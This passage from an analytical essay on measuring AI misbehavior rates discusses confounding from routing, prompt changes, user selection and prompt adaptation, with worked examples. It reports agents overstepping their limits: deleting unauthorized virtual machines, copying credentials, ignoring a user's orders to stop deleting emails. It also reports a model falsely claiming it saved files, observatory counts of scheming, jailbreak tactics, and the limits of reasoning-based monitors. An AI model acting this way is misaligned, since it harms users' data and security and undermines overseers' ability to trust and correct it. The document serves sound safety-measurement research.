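or 7.8% when $a$ is a tenth. The experts designed these conversations to be difficult, so failures in real use should be much rarer, but the dependence on $a$ would remain.

The claude.ai app and the API also respond differently when Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted subject such as cybersecurity. The app passes the request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, while the API blocks the request by default. Some replies in a Fable 5 session on claude.ai therefore come from a model with different weights.

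Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to a later Claude system prompt that Willison (2026) quotes. A misbehavior rate calculated from real traffic in June would therefore cover only a few days of use by the earliest adopters, too little to support much of a conclusion.

A system prompt can also make a model perform worse. In the equivalent child-safety test, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 92% without a system prompt to 85% on claude.ai, while Fable 5's rose from 88% to 96%. System prompts can also make models refuse harmless questions more often. On single harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 never refused without a system prompt but refused 0.45% of the time on claude.ai.

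### The two-by-two test

Anthropic's table does not show how much of the 38-point improvement came from the June edits. The company gives no score for Fable 5 under the earlier claude.ai prompt, so the older instructions may account for much of the gain. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't help much, because Anthropic publishes a separate prompt for each model and the two may have run under different prompts.

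To separate the causes, a developer needs all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts. Each combination should answer the same conversations, and the same grader should judge them all. In this invented example, the figures are incidents per 100,000 turns:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 30 |
| New weights | 120 | 36 |

A developer that released the new weights and the new prompt on the same day would see the rate fall from 40 to 36 and might report a 10% improvement. But the new prompt hides most of a serious regression in the new weights, which misbehave three times as often as the old ones under the old prompt and 20% more often under the new prompt.

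Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate with weights $i$ and prompt $j$, where 0 means old and 1 means new. The interaction, which arises because both changed together, is

$$r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00} = 36 - 120 - 30 + 40 = -74$$

Relative to the old configuration, the new weights alone add 80 incidents and the new prompt alone removes 10. The interaction between them removes another 74, which gives the observed change of −4. An analyst who wants only two numbers can split the interaction equally, as Kitagawa's formula does, to get +43 for the weights and −47 for the prompt, but neither number describes what any user would experience. With an interaction this large, the four rates are more informative than any division of the total.

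Nobody plans to release the old weights with the new prompt, but the developer needs to test that combination to tell whether the new prompt is better in general or mainly repairs a fault in the new weights. Here the new prompt lowers the old model's rate by a quarter and the new model's by 70%, so it mainly repairs a fault in the new weights. Removing the prompt later, or shortening it to save computing costs, would be much riskier with the new weights than with the old ones.

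We can also use the full table to predict what happens outside the company's app. Suppose that all traffic used the old prompt before the release and that some API customers keep it afterward. If a share $a$ of traffic combines the new weights with the old prompt, the overall rate is $36 + 84a$. This exceeds the earlier rate of 40 once $a$ is above about 4.8%, even though the rate falls from 40 to 36 for everyone who uses the new prompt.

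Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether rates are compared as differences or ratios. If the new weights had a rate of 90 under the new prompt instead of 36, the prompt would cut both models' rates by a quarter, so the ratios would show no interaction. The formula above, which uses differences, would still give an interaction of −20. Differences are more useful for counting extra incidents, and ratios for judging whether the prompt works equally well on both models.

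Interactions also take more data to measure than simple differences, because the errors of four rates combine. With 100,000 replies in each cell, the four incident counts are 40, 30, 120 and 36. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of the counts, or about 15, so an interaction of −74 is clearly different from zero. The remaining difference between the weights under the new prompt is only 6 incidents, with a standard error of about 8. The developer would need roughly a million replies per cell to distinguish that difference from zero with reasonable confidence.

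Replaying recorded conversations is the safest way to fill in the table, because it exposes no users to the combination with 120 incidents. But a standard replay generates a single reply, and the failures in Anthropic's self-harm test arose over whole conversations. To test for such failures, a developer could use simulated users, as Anthropic did, or randomly assign real users to the combinations it considers safe enough to release.

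## Who ends up using which model: user choice, routing and changed prompting

Outside a trial, people pick a model from a menu, get one through their subscription, or have software choose one after reading their request. Because this assignment isn't random, two models in the same product can receive very different requests in the same week. Comparing their misbehavior rates over that week rules out the season and world events as explanations for a gap, but differences between their users could still explain it.

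In the notation used for replays, $r(B \to A)$ is model B's rate on the requests that went to model A. If we ignore differences between a replay and the real product, the gap between the two raw rates is

$$r(A \to A) - r(B \to B) = \big[r(A \to A) - r(B \to A)\big] + \big[r(B \to A) - r(B \to B)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two models on the requests A received. The second measures how much riskier A's requests were than B's, by comparing B's incident rates on the two sets. Suppose A has 50 incidents per 100,000 replies and B has 20, but B would have had 60 on A's requests. A looks worse by 30 incidents per 100,000, even though its rate is 10 lower than B's would have been on the same requests.

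### The people who stayed with GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT accounts lost GPT-4o as soon as they received the new model. After many users objected, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and on August 12 he announced that it was in the menu by default for all paying users (Willison, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, this included the Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans. People with free accounts could not choose it.

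On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and most use had moved to GPT-5.2. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers would keep GPT-4o until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

OpenAI has published little about who these users were. It brought the model back after some Plus and Pro subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Those subscribers complained in August and may differ from the people still using the model in January. The company has not published GPT-4o's misbehavior rate among its last users, what they talked about or how many messages they sent. The 0.1% is also hard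 to interpret, because most of the people counted may have been unable to choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, the 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose it.

As users leave a model, those who remain become less typical. Suppose that conversations with strongly attached users produce 200 incidents per 100,000 replies and everyone else's produce 20. When attached users account for a tenth of the old model's replies, its overall rate is 38. If enough other users leave that attached users account for half of the replies, the rate rises to 110, nearly triple, even though neither the model's weights nor anyone's behavior in conversation has changed.

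The retirement also sent these users to newer models, but that probably explains little of the rise in emotional reliance between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.2 traffic ended two weeks before GPT-4o's retirement, and its GPT-5.4 sample began four weeks after it. Between the two samples, the rate of replies flagged for emotional reliance rose by 19.5 per 100,000. If former GPT-4o users received 0.1% of the replies, or 100 in every 100,000, about one in five of those would have to be flagged to explain the increase. If they were ten times as active as other people, about one in fifty would. Both rates seem too high, especially since the study covered only the "Thinking" models, which people who missed GPT-4o's conversational style were unlikely to choose.

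To compare GPT-4o with its successor fairly, a developer has to test both on the same conversations, not on the ones each model's users choose. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. An updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health problems, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and the conversations were much harder than average. But if both models answered the same conversations, the difference can't be due to loyal users staying with GPT-4o.

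### How routing moves incidents between models

Routing is the automatic choice of a model for each request. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router that picked between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. It was testing this by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decided message by message and that the switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

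An invented example shows how routing affects each model's record. On ordinary requests, a quick model has 10 incidents per 100,000 replies and a reasoning model has 8. On sensitive requests, the rates are 1,000 per 100,000 for the quick model and 500 for the reasoning model. At first, the quick model answers 990,000 ordinary requests and 10,000 sensitive ones, while the reasoning model answers 200,000 requests, all ordinary. Then a router starts sending all the sensitive requests to the reasoning model.

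| | Replies | Incidents | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model, before routing | 1,000,000 | 199 | 19.9 |
| Quick model, after routing | 990,000 | 99 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning model, before routing | 200,000 | 16 | 8.0 |
| Reasoning model, after routing | 210,000 | 66 | 31.4 |
| Both models, before routing | 1,200,000 | 215 | 17.9 |
| Both models, after routing | 1,200,000 | 165 | 13.8 |

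Routing halves the quick model's rate and almost quadruples the reasoning model's, although neither model has changed. The reasoning model misbehaves less often than the quick model on both ordinary and sensitive requests, but after routing its overall rate is three times as high, so comparing the two models' overall rates would be misleading. The combined rate shows the benefit of routing, which is 50 fewer incidents.

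Both models' rates can fall without any reduction in total incidents. Suppose the developer makes the router more cautious, so that it also diverts 90,000 borderline requests, on which either model has 20 incidents per 100,000 replies. The quick model loses requests that were riskier than its average, so its rate falls from 10 to 9. The reasoning model gains requests that are safer than its average, so its rate falls from 31.4 to 28. The total is still 165 incidents. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. It occurs when a better scan moves borderline patients from the "early" to the "advanced" group and survival appears to improve in both.

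A router could shift most bad responses to users with mental health problems from one model's record to another's by diverting less than a thousandth of messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, of suicidal thoughts in 0.05%, and of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.03%. Together, these are at most 90 messages in 100,000. In GPT-5.4's traffic, OpenAI found about five bad responses to users with mental health problems per 100,000 turns.

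ChatGPT's routing also changed during the periods that OpenAI's researchers used to compare its models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its quick model, on October 3, 2025, and started sending sensitive messages to it instead of to a reasoning model. GPT-5 Thinking would therefore have gained some of ChatGPT's hardest conversations in late September and lost many of them soon afterward, both within the single deployment that the researchers sampled. These shifts may partly explain the drift they found within deployments.

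Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note dated December 11, 2025, that ended automatic switching to reasoning for people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. The researchers' sample of GPT-5.2 Thinking begins on the same day. If their samples included messages that the router had passed on, the new model had fewer users from the Free and Go plans than its predecessor, and the remaining users were more likely to have chosen a reasoning model deliberately. This may have contributed to the large prefix shift in sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as may the holidays and the model's own influence on its conversations.

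The same problem applies to OpenAI's claim that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by an estimated 65% in October 2025. The company attributes the fall to an improved model and additional safeguards, and it had also started rerouting sensitive conversations in the same period. The figure covers ChatGPT as a whole, so the fall can't be credited to the new model alone.

Anthropic's apps pass Claude Fable 5's restricted requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic lists the restricted subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs, and frontier AI development. When people try to get hacking help from Fable 5, this routing would raise Opus 4.8's misuse rate and lower Fable 5's. The apps also divert some harmless requests because Anthropic chose broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. The fallback is defined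 as the latest Opus, so releasing a new Opus model changes which model answers these requests even if Fable 5 stays the same. Similarly, OpenAI's coding tool Codex may pass requests that resemble cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, though the company expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

Providers also route users because of cost and capacity. In March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking were moved to GPT-5.4 mini, so the smaller model received the heaviest users' later requests. Since October 2026, paying users of ChatGPT's chat tab have had GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users have had GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A raw comparison of Sol and Luna would therefore also reflect any differences between subscribers and mostly nonpaying users.

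A developer can reduce the confusion by recording both the model a user selected and the model that wrote each reply. Counting incidents by selected model measures what happens to people who choose that model, including any effect of routing, while counting by answering model shows which model produced the incidents. Neither method works well for harm that builds up over a conversation, because when each message is routed separately, several models can write replies in the same conversation.

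The developer could use the router's threshold to isolate the effect of the weights. If the router diverts every message with a risk score above 0.50, messages scoring 0.49 and 0.51 should be almost alike, but different models answer them. A difference in incident rates between the two groups is then probably due to the models. This method needs many messages close to the threshold, and it can't be used to compare the models on the most dangerous messages, which score far higher.

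### The same GPT-4o snapshot with two pools of users

An outcome can depend on who is using the model even when the snapshot is fixed and there is no router. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined how people respond when a chatbot refuses a request. The study measured whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply, which Kireyev calls re-engagement. It did not measure misbehavior.

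People who make risky requests are often less likely to continue a conversation whatever the model replies, so comparing all refused conversations with all answered ones would be misleading. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for what people had asked reduced the gap to about 3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

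Kireyev's adjustment uses the randomness in how language models generate text, which means the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Ten logged conversations with one GPT-4 Turbo snapshot opened with the same request for an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which a character hypnotizes her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once, and because the prompts were identical, the difference was due to chance.

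Exact repeats are too rare to carry the whole study, so Kireyev also compares similar prompts. Each opening message becomes a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, plus a score for how risky it is. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user would have been to continue if the chatbot had answered. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the estimate was 29%, and the user in fact left. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ the same after an answer. With $T = 1$ for conversations that the model really refused, the study estimates

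$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

or the average change in re-engagement that refusals caused among the people who received them.

The WildChat data includes two pools of GPT-4o conversations, one sampled from general traffic and the other enriched with risky prompts. A refusal lowered re-engagement by 7.6 points in general traffic (95% interval 2.7 to 12.6) and by 2.9 points in the enriched pool (1.5 to 4.4). Both pools came from the August 2024 snapshot of the model, on the same website and over overlapping months. Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends on the users as well as the model.

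The evidence for that difference is modest. The two intervals overlap, and if the pools are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The pools are also more alike than you would expect from their names. Both estimates use only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, and the median score among those prompts was slightly higher in the general pool. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the order is reversed, with an estimated adverse effect of 1.0 points in general traffic and 4.9 in the enriched pool, though neither is distinguishable from zero.

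The GPT-3.5 Turbo data are clearer evidence that particular users matter. The model's refusals seemed to increase re-engagement by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to +22.2. In that pool, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. When Kireyev matched each refused prompt only with prompts from other people, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points. The apparent increase had come largely from a group of persistent users.

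The method assumes that nothing outside the prompt's measured content and risk score influences both the refusal and the user's next step. A jailbreak phrase that the 1,024 numbers fail to capture could violate this, since it might both provoke a refusal and indicate a persistent user. The method also needs similar prompts to be sometimes answered and sometimes refused, so it can't give precise estimates for models that refuse very predictably. It assumes that conversations don't affect one another, but many users in the logs submitted the same prompt repeatedly. It also treats all refusals, whether curt or apologetic, as the same kind of event.

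An incidental result in the study's appendix is more relevant to misbehavior rates because it concerns a model's behavior. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of the prompts in its risky pool that month and 25.4% in March 2024, although its weights and sampling settings stayed the same. Kireyev attributes the drift to changes in what people asked. Consistent with this, a conversation's date barely improved the prediction of refusals once the statistical model included the prompt's content and risk score. Refusing is not misbehavior, but a count of bad replies from the same snapshot could have shifted just as much.

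### People write different prompts for different models

Choice and routing determine which model receives a request, but the model also influences what its users write. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, randomly assigned participants to one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, and asked them to write prompts that would recreate a target image. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. The researchers then gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that other participants had written for DALL-E 2, which produced only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, and this was true of participants at every level of skill.

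Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, so the model must have caused the difference in their prompts. The experiment is old and concerned image quality rather than misbehavior, but it shows that a replay can miss a large part of a new model's effect.

Kireyev's study has newer but less rigorous evidence from chatbots. After a refusal, 58% of users' messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics such as role play or threats. After an answer, 6.5% of messages used such tactics. The refused users had made riskier requests to begin with, so part of this gap must have existed before the refusal, and the percentages are not adjusted for that difference.

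Suppose, though, that the refusals caused the whole gap, and that users are equally likely to continue after a refusal or an answer. A model that refuses 5% of opening requests would then see jailbreak tactics in

$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 6.5\% \approx 7.2\%$$

of users' second messages, and a model that refuses 20% would see them in 9.2%. If jailbreaks work equally often on both, the stricter model would give more bad replies to second messages because it had refused more first ones.

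### A confounder or an effect of the model

In a company's logs, changed prompting looks like the selection of users, since in both cases one model receives riskier requests than another. If lonely people tend to choose GPT-4o, and conversations with lonely people go wrong more often, loneliness is a confounder that raises GPT-4o's incident rate without GPT-4o causing the increase. With changed prompting, the model causes people to write differently, and what they write leads to incidents. If GPT-4o's flattery encouraged people to bring it more grandiose plans, its bad replies to those plans were a consequence of the model.

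Randomly assigning people to models separates differences in who uses each model from changes in how people prompt it. Random assignment would spread lonely people evenly between the models, but people would still adapt their prompts to whichever model they got. An analyst who instead adjusts for every difference in prompts removes part of the model's effect along with the confounder, as in Pearl's example of blood pressure measured after treatment.

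A developer can measure both parts by combining a randomized trial with a replay. In this invented example, half the users get the old model and half the new one for several months. The developer then replays each group's prompts through both models, and the figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

| | Prompts written for the old model | Prompts written for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 32 |
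| New model | 15 | 24 |

The new model has a 25% lower rate on either set of prompts. But people with the new model write prompts that lead to 60% more incidents with either model, perhaps because they trust the new one with more delicate matters. The full effect of switching a user to the new model is therefore a 20% increase, from 20 to 24.

A replay before release would forecast a fall from 20 to 15, because the only prompts available are those people wrote for the old model. That forecast shows whether the new weights handle familiar requests better, but a developer deciding how many human reviewers or crisis specialists it will need should plan for 24. A replay on the new model's traffic after an ordinary release would reveal the riskier prompts, but not whether existing users had changed their habits or different people had started using the model.

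Even a trial can underestimate how much users adapt to a new model. People need time to learn what a model will do, so a two-week test may end before their prompts have changed much. Users also share what they learn. If someone in the new model's group posts a jailbreak that works on both models, people in the other group can use it too. The difference between the groups then shrinks, even though the release has made both riskier.

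## More agents, more incidents: public reports and OpenAI's internal coding traffic

People also adapt to more capable models by giving them longer jobs with less supervision. An agent then has more chances to do something its user did not want, even if it is as careful at each step as before. The best-known public count of AI misbehavior rose steeply between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, as people used agents more, and nobody can tell from the count how much of the rise came from the models themselves. OpenAI's narrower measurement, taken from its employees' coding sessions, comes closer to isolating the model's effect.

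### Collecting incidents from posts on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for signs of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share. It also counts milder cases, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and first results.

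The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. An inexpensive language model discarded about 95% of them, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows the behavior, and scheming or something related to it must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

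There were 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase that is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.6 scored all the posts, so a change of grader can't explain the increase either. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the consensus of two experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. That comparison slightly favors the model, because a consensus of two people is less erratic than either person alone.

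Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum to qualify, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The count is therefore sensitive to how clear the evidence in people's posts is, and agents tend to leave clear evidence. For example, a log of commands that ends with a deleted folder is harder to dispute than a chatbot's evasive answer.

A case enters the count only if somebody uses an AI system, the system misbehaves, and a user notices and posts convincing evidence. The number of incidents is

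$$N = U \times r \times s$$

where $U$ is the amount of use, $r$ is the number of incidents per unit of use and $s$ is the share of incidents that reach the count. A 4.9-fold rise in $N$ could come from any of the three.

### Adjusting for discussion but not for use

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with two measures of posting volume. Between the first and last months, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of the screened posts, so a general increase in talk about AI misbehavior is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

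If $s$ grew in line with the screened posts, $U \times r$ grew about 2.9-fold. Incidents per unit of use then rose about 1.4-fold if agent use doubled over the same months, but didn't rise if it tripled.

Dividing the incident count by the volume of discussion can overcorrect, because some of the growth in discussion comes from new users of agents having new things to complain about, or from worse behavior by the models. It can also undercorrect, because the screened posts include complaints about chatbots as well as agents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases the observatory recorded in 2026. If developers account for most incidents but only a small part of the discussion, a surge in their use of agents would raise the incident count much more than the volume of discussion.

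Many agent products came out during the study. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, appeared in November 2025, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the same month, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of the incidents could not have happened in a chat window, where a model with the same weights could at most have suggested the actions. An OpenClaw agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Eastern Eye describes a later case in which an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could get in.

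Agent use may have grown fast enough to account for the entire increase. The midpoints of the first and last months are about 17 weeks apart, so use would have had to double every seven and a half weeks to grow 4.9-fold. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which is at least that fast. But Claude Code is only one product, and its use may have grown more slowly in the autumn. A later Anthropic study found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This supports a large rise in adoption, but it doesn't measure how much work agents did in each project.

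Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme, and that wider deployment of agents, heavier use of them or new posting habits could also have produced the increase. To estimate a rate, they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but didn't, which they can't learn from X.

### A doubling in July 2026

The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which credits findings shared with The Guardian. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary, gives an exact count of 306, up 93.67%, which implies 158 in June. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) has the same figures,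 but it is an AI-generated entry based on press coverage, so it is not independent evidence.

July may not have been a record, because the 32 days to March 12 had 319 incidents, or 10.0 a day, while July had 306, or 9.9 a day. July could still be the highest calendar month, or the observatory may have changed its method since March. June was also a low month to compare July with. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late August, an average of at least 200 a month.

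If the figures are comparable, the daily count fell by about half between late winter and June and then doubled within a month. Agent use is very unlikely to have halved in the spring, so adoption alone can't explain both changes. Users' attention may have shifted, or one troublesome product may have lost and then regained popularity. New models may also have contributed in July. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, and the company's tests had found that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5. To check whether Sol raised the public count, the observatory would need each model's incident count and share of agent use.

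### Why longer runs go wrong more often

Adoption includes more than the number of users, because the same people can also give their agents longer tasks. Suppose that each action has a probability $p$ of being an incident, independently of the others. The probability that a task with $n$ actions contains at least one incident is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

and the approximation is good as long as $np$ is small. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

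| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002% |
| 200 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 18% |

A 200-action task is a hundred times as likely to go wrong as a 2-action task, even though the agent is equally reliable at every step. A rate per action would not show this difference. The observatory's count of incidents is not divided by any measure of use, so it would rise with the total number of actions.

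A few long tasks can account for much of that total. For example, if 99 of every 100 tasks take 2 actions each and the other takes 200, the total is 398 actions. If the long task grows to 400 actions, the total rises to 598 and the expected number of incidents rises by about half, even though the typical task still takes 2 actions.

Real actions are not independent. An agent that misreads an instruction at the start may repeat the same error fifty times, so incidents are concentrated in fewer tasks than the formula predicts. Long runs can also fail in ways that short ones don't. In one of the observatory's cases, Opus 4.6 told a user twice that it had saved some files to disk. It had only kept them in its context window, the text a model can use at one time, and the data disappeared when the window filled and the software condensed the text to make room. If such failures are common, the risk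 per action rises as a run goes on, and a task's total risk grows faster than its length.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's study of autonomy has some of the best public evidence on run length. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Anthropic calls each of these periods a turn. One turn can include many actions, unlike the single ChatGPT replies that OpenAI counts.

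The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic suspects that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work.

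These longer turns probably raised the number of incidents less than the growth in users did. Turn length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th. Even if all of the longest 1% of turns had grown by 20 minutes, the average turn would have lengthened by only 12 seconds. Doubling the user base over a similar period would roughly double the number of turns. However, minutes are an imperfect measure of actions, because a faster model does more in each minute and several agents can work in parallel.

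Experienced users also supervise Claude Code differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

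Experience may explain only part of the difference. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start.

Rapid growth can hide this trend, because newcomers approve everything automatically less often. Suppose experienced users do so in 40% of sessions and newcomers in 20%. If the experienced users' share of sessions falls from a half to a quarter, the overall rate drops from 30% to 25%, even though nobody has become more cautious. A similar effect may explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the user base was doubling. Anthropic suggests the newcomers as one reason and the return from holiday hobby projects to more tightly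 defined office work as another. An influx of users can therefore raise the total number of incidents while lowering the number per session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, so automatic approval matters less than it would if they often refused. The prompts still have some value because the 3% that users refuse may include the most dangerous actions, but a person who approves almost every request is a weak safeguard. Removing the prompts may have a bigger effect by letting the agent continue without waiting for approval.

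Anthropic has made auto mode, which removes most of this manual review, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that Claude works for longer stretches in this mode. Switching to auto mode could therefore reduce incidents per action but increase incidents per task, without any change to the model's weights.

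### Replaying coding sessions with simulated tools

OpenAI has tried to keep the tasks the same across models by replaying recorded coding sessions, much as it replays ChatGPT conversations. Coding sessions are harder to replay because an agent's actions change the files and machines it works with. If the new model runs a command that the old one never ran, the recording contains no result for that command, and running it for real could delete somebody's data.

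For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI therefore had another AI model simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, the simulator wrote a plausible result. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and connected services that it could read but not change.

To check how realistic the replayed sessions were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one replayed, and asked which was real. The model chose the replayed session 42% of the time. With a perfect simulation, it would have done so 50% of the time, so the replayed sessions were hard but not impossible to tell from real ones.

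The recorded sessions came from OpenAI employees, some using GPT-5.5 and others an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 and the finished GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every session from the same point. Another AI model, the monitor, then read the agent's reasoning and assigned its final turn a category of misbehavior and a severity from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, switching off monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading passwords or private data to unapproved services. Severity 4 covers behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not seen GPT-5.6 Sol do anything at that level.

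GPT-5.6 Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the replay. Monitoring of employees' real sessions with the new model showed a similar increase, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. In one real case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, the user had asked the agent only to keep a job running, but it copied login credentials from a hidden cache to a different machine to restart the job.

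### Why the replay points to the model

Both models started from the same sessions, so more users, longer tasks or riskier requests can't explain why one overstepped more often. The observatory's figures don't allow this comparison. The recorded sessions also include some of the work people gave the new model.

The replay and the monitoring both found an increase, and because they have different weaknesses, their agreement is much better evidence than either result alone. The simulator may treat the two models unequally, because a more persistent agent tries more unrecorded commands and so gets more invented results. A strange invented error message might provoke it into a risky workaround, but the increase also appeared in real sessions, which use real tools. Employees may have given the new model harder jobs in those sessions, but that can't fully explain the increase, because it also appeared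 in the replay.

The monitor relies on what a model writes in its reasoning, which is a possible source of error in both. In a separate test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, which makes destructive behavior easier to detect even if it is no more frequent. But in tests with broken tools and impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was harder to spot from its reasoning than GPT-5.5's. The monitor could therefore have overcounted or undercounted the new model's incidents relative to the old one's. OpenAI could settle this by having people check a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning.

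A test that doesn't depend on the monitor provides weak evidence in the same direction. In it, a coding agent works on a task in a folder where someone else's changes have appeared, and the score measures how well the agent avoids overwriting them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. However, OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. If GPT-5.5 still had such a prompt in this comparison, the prompt may explain some of the gap.

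### Reasoning effort and persistent prompts

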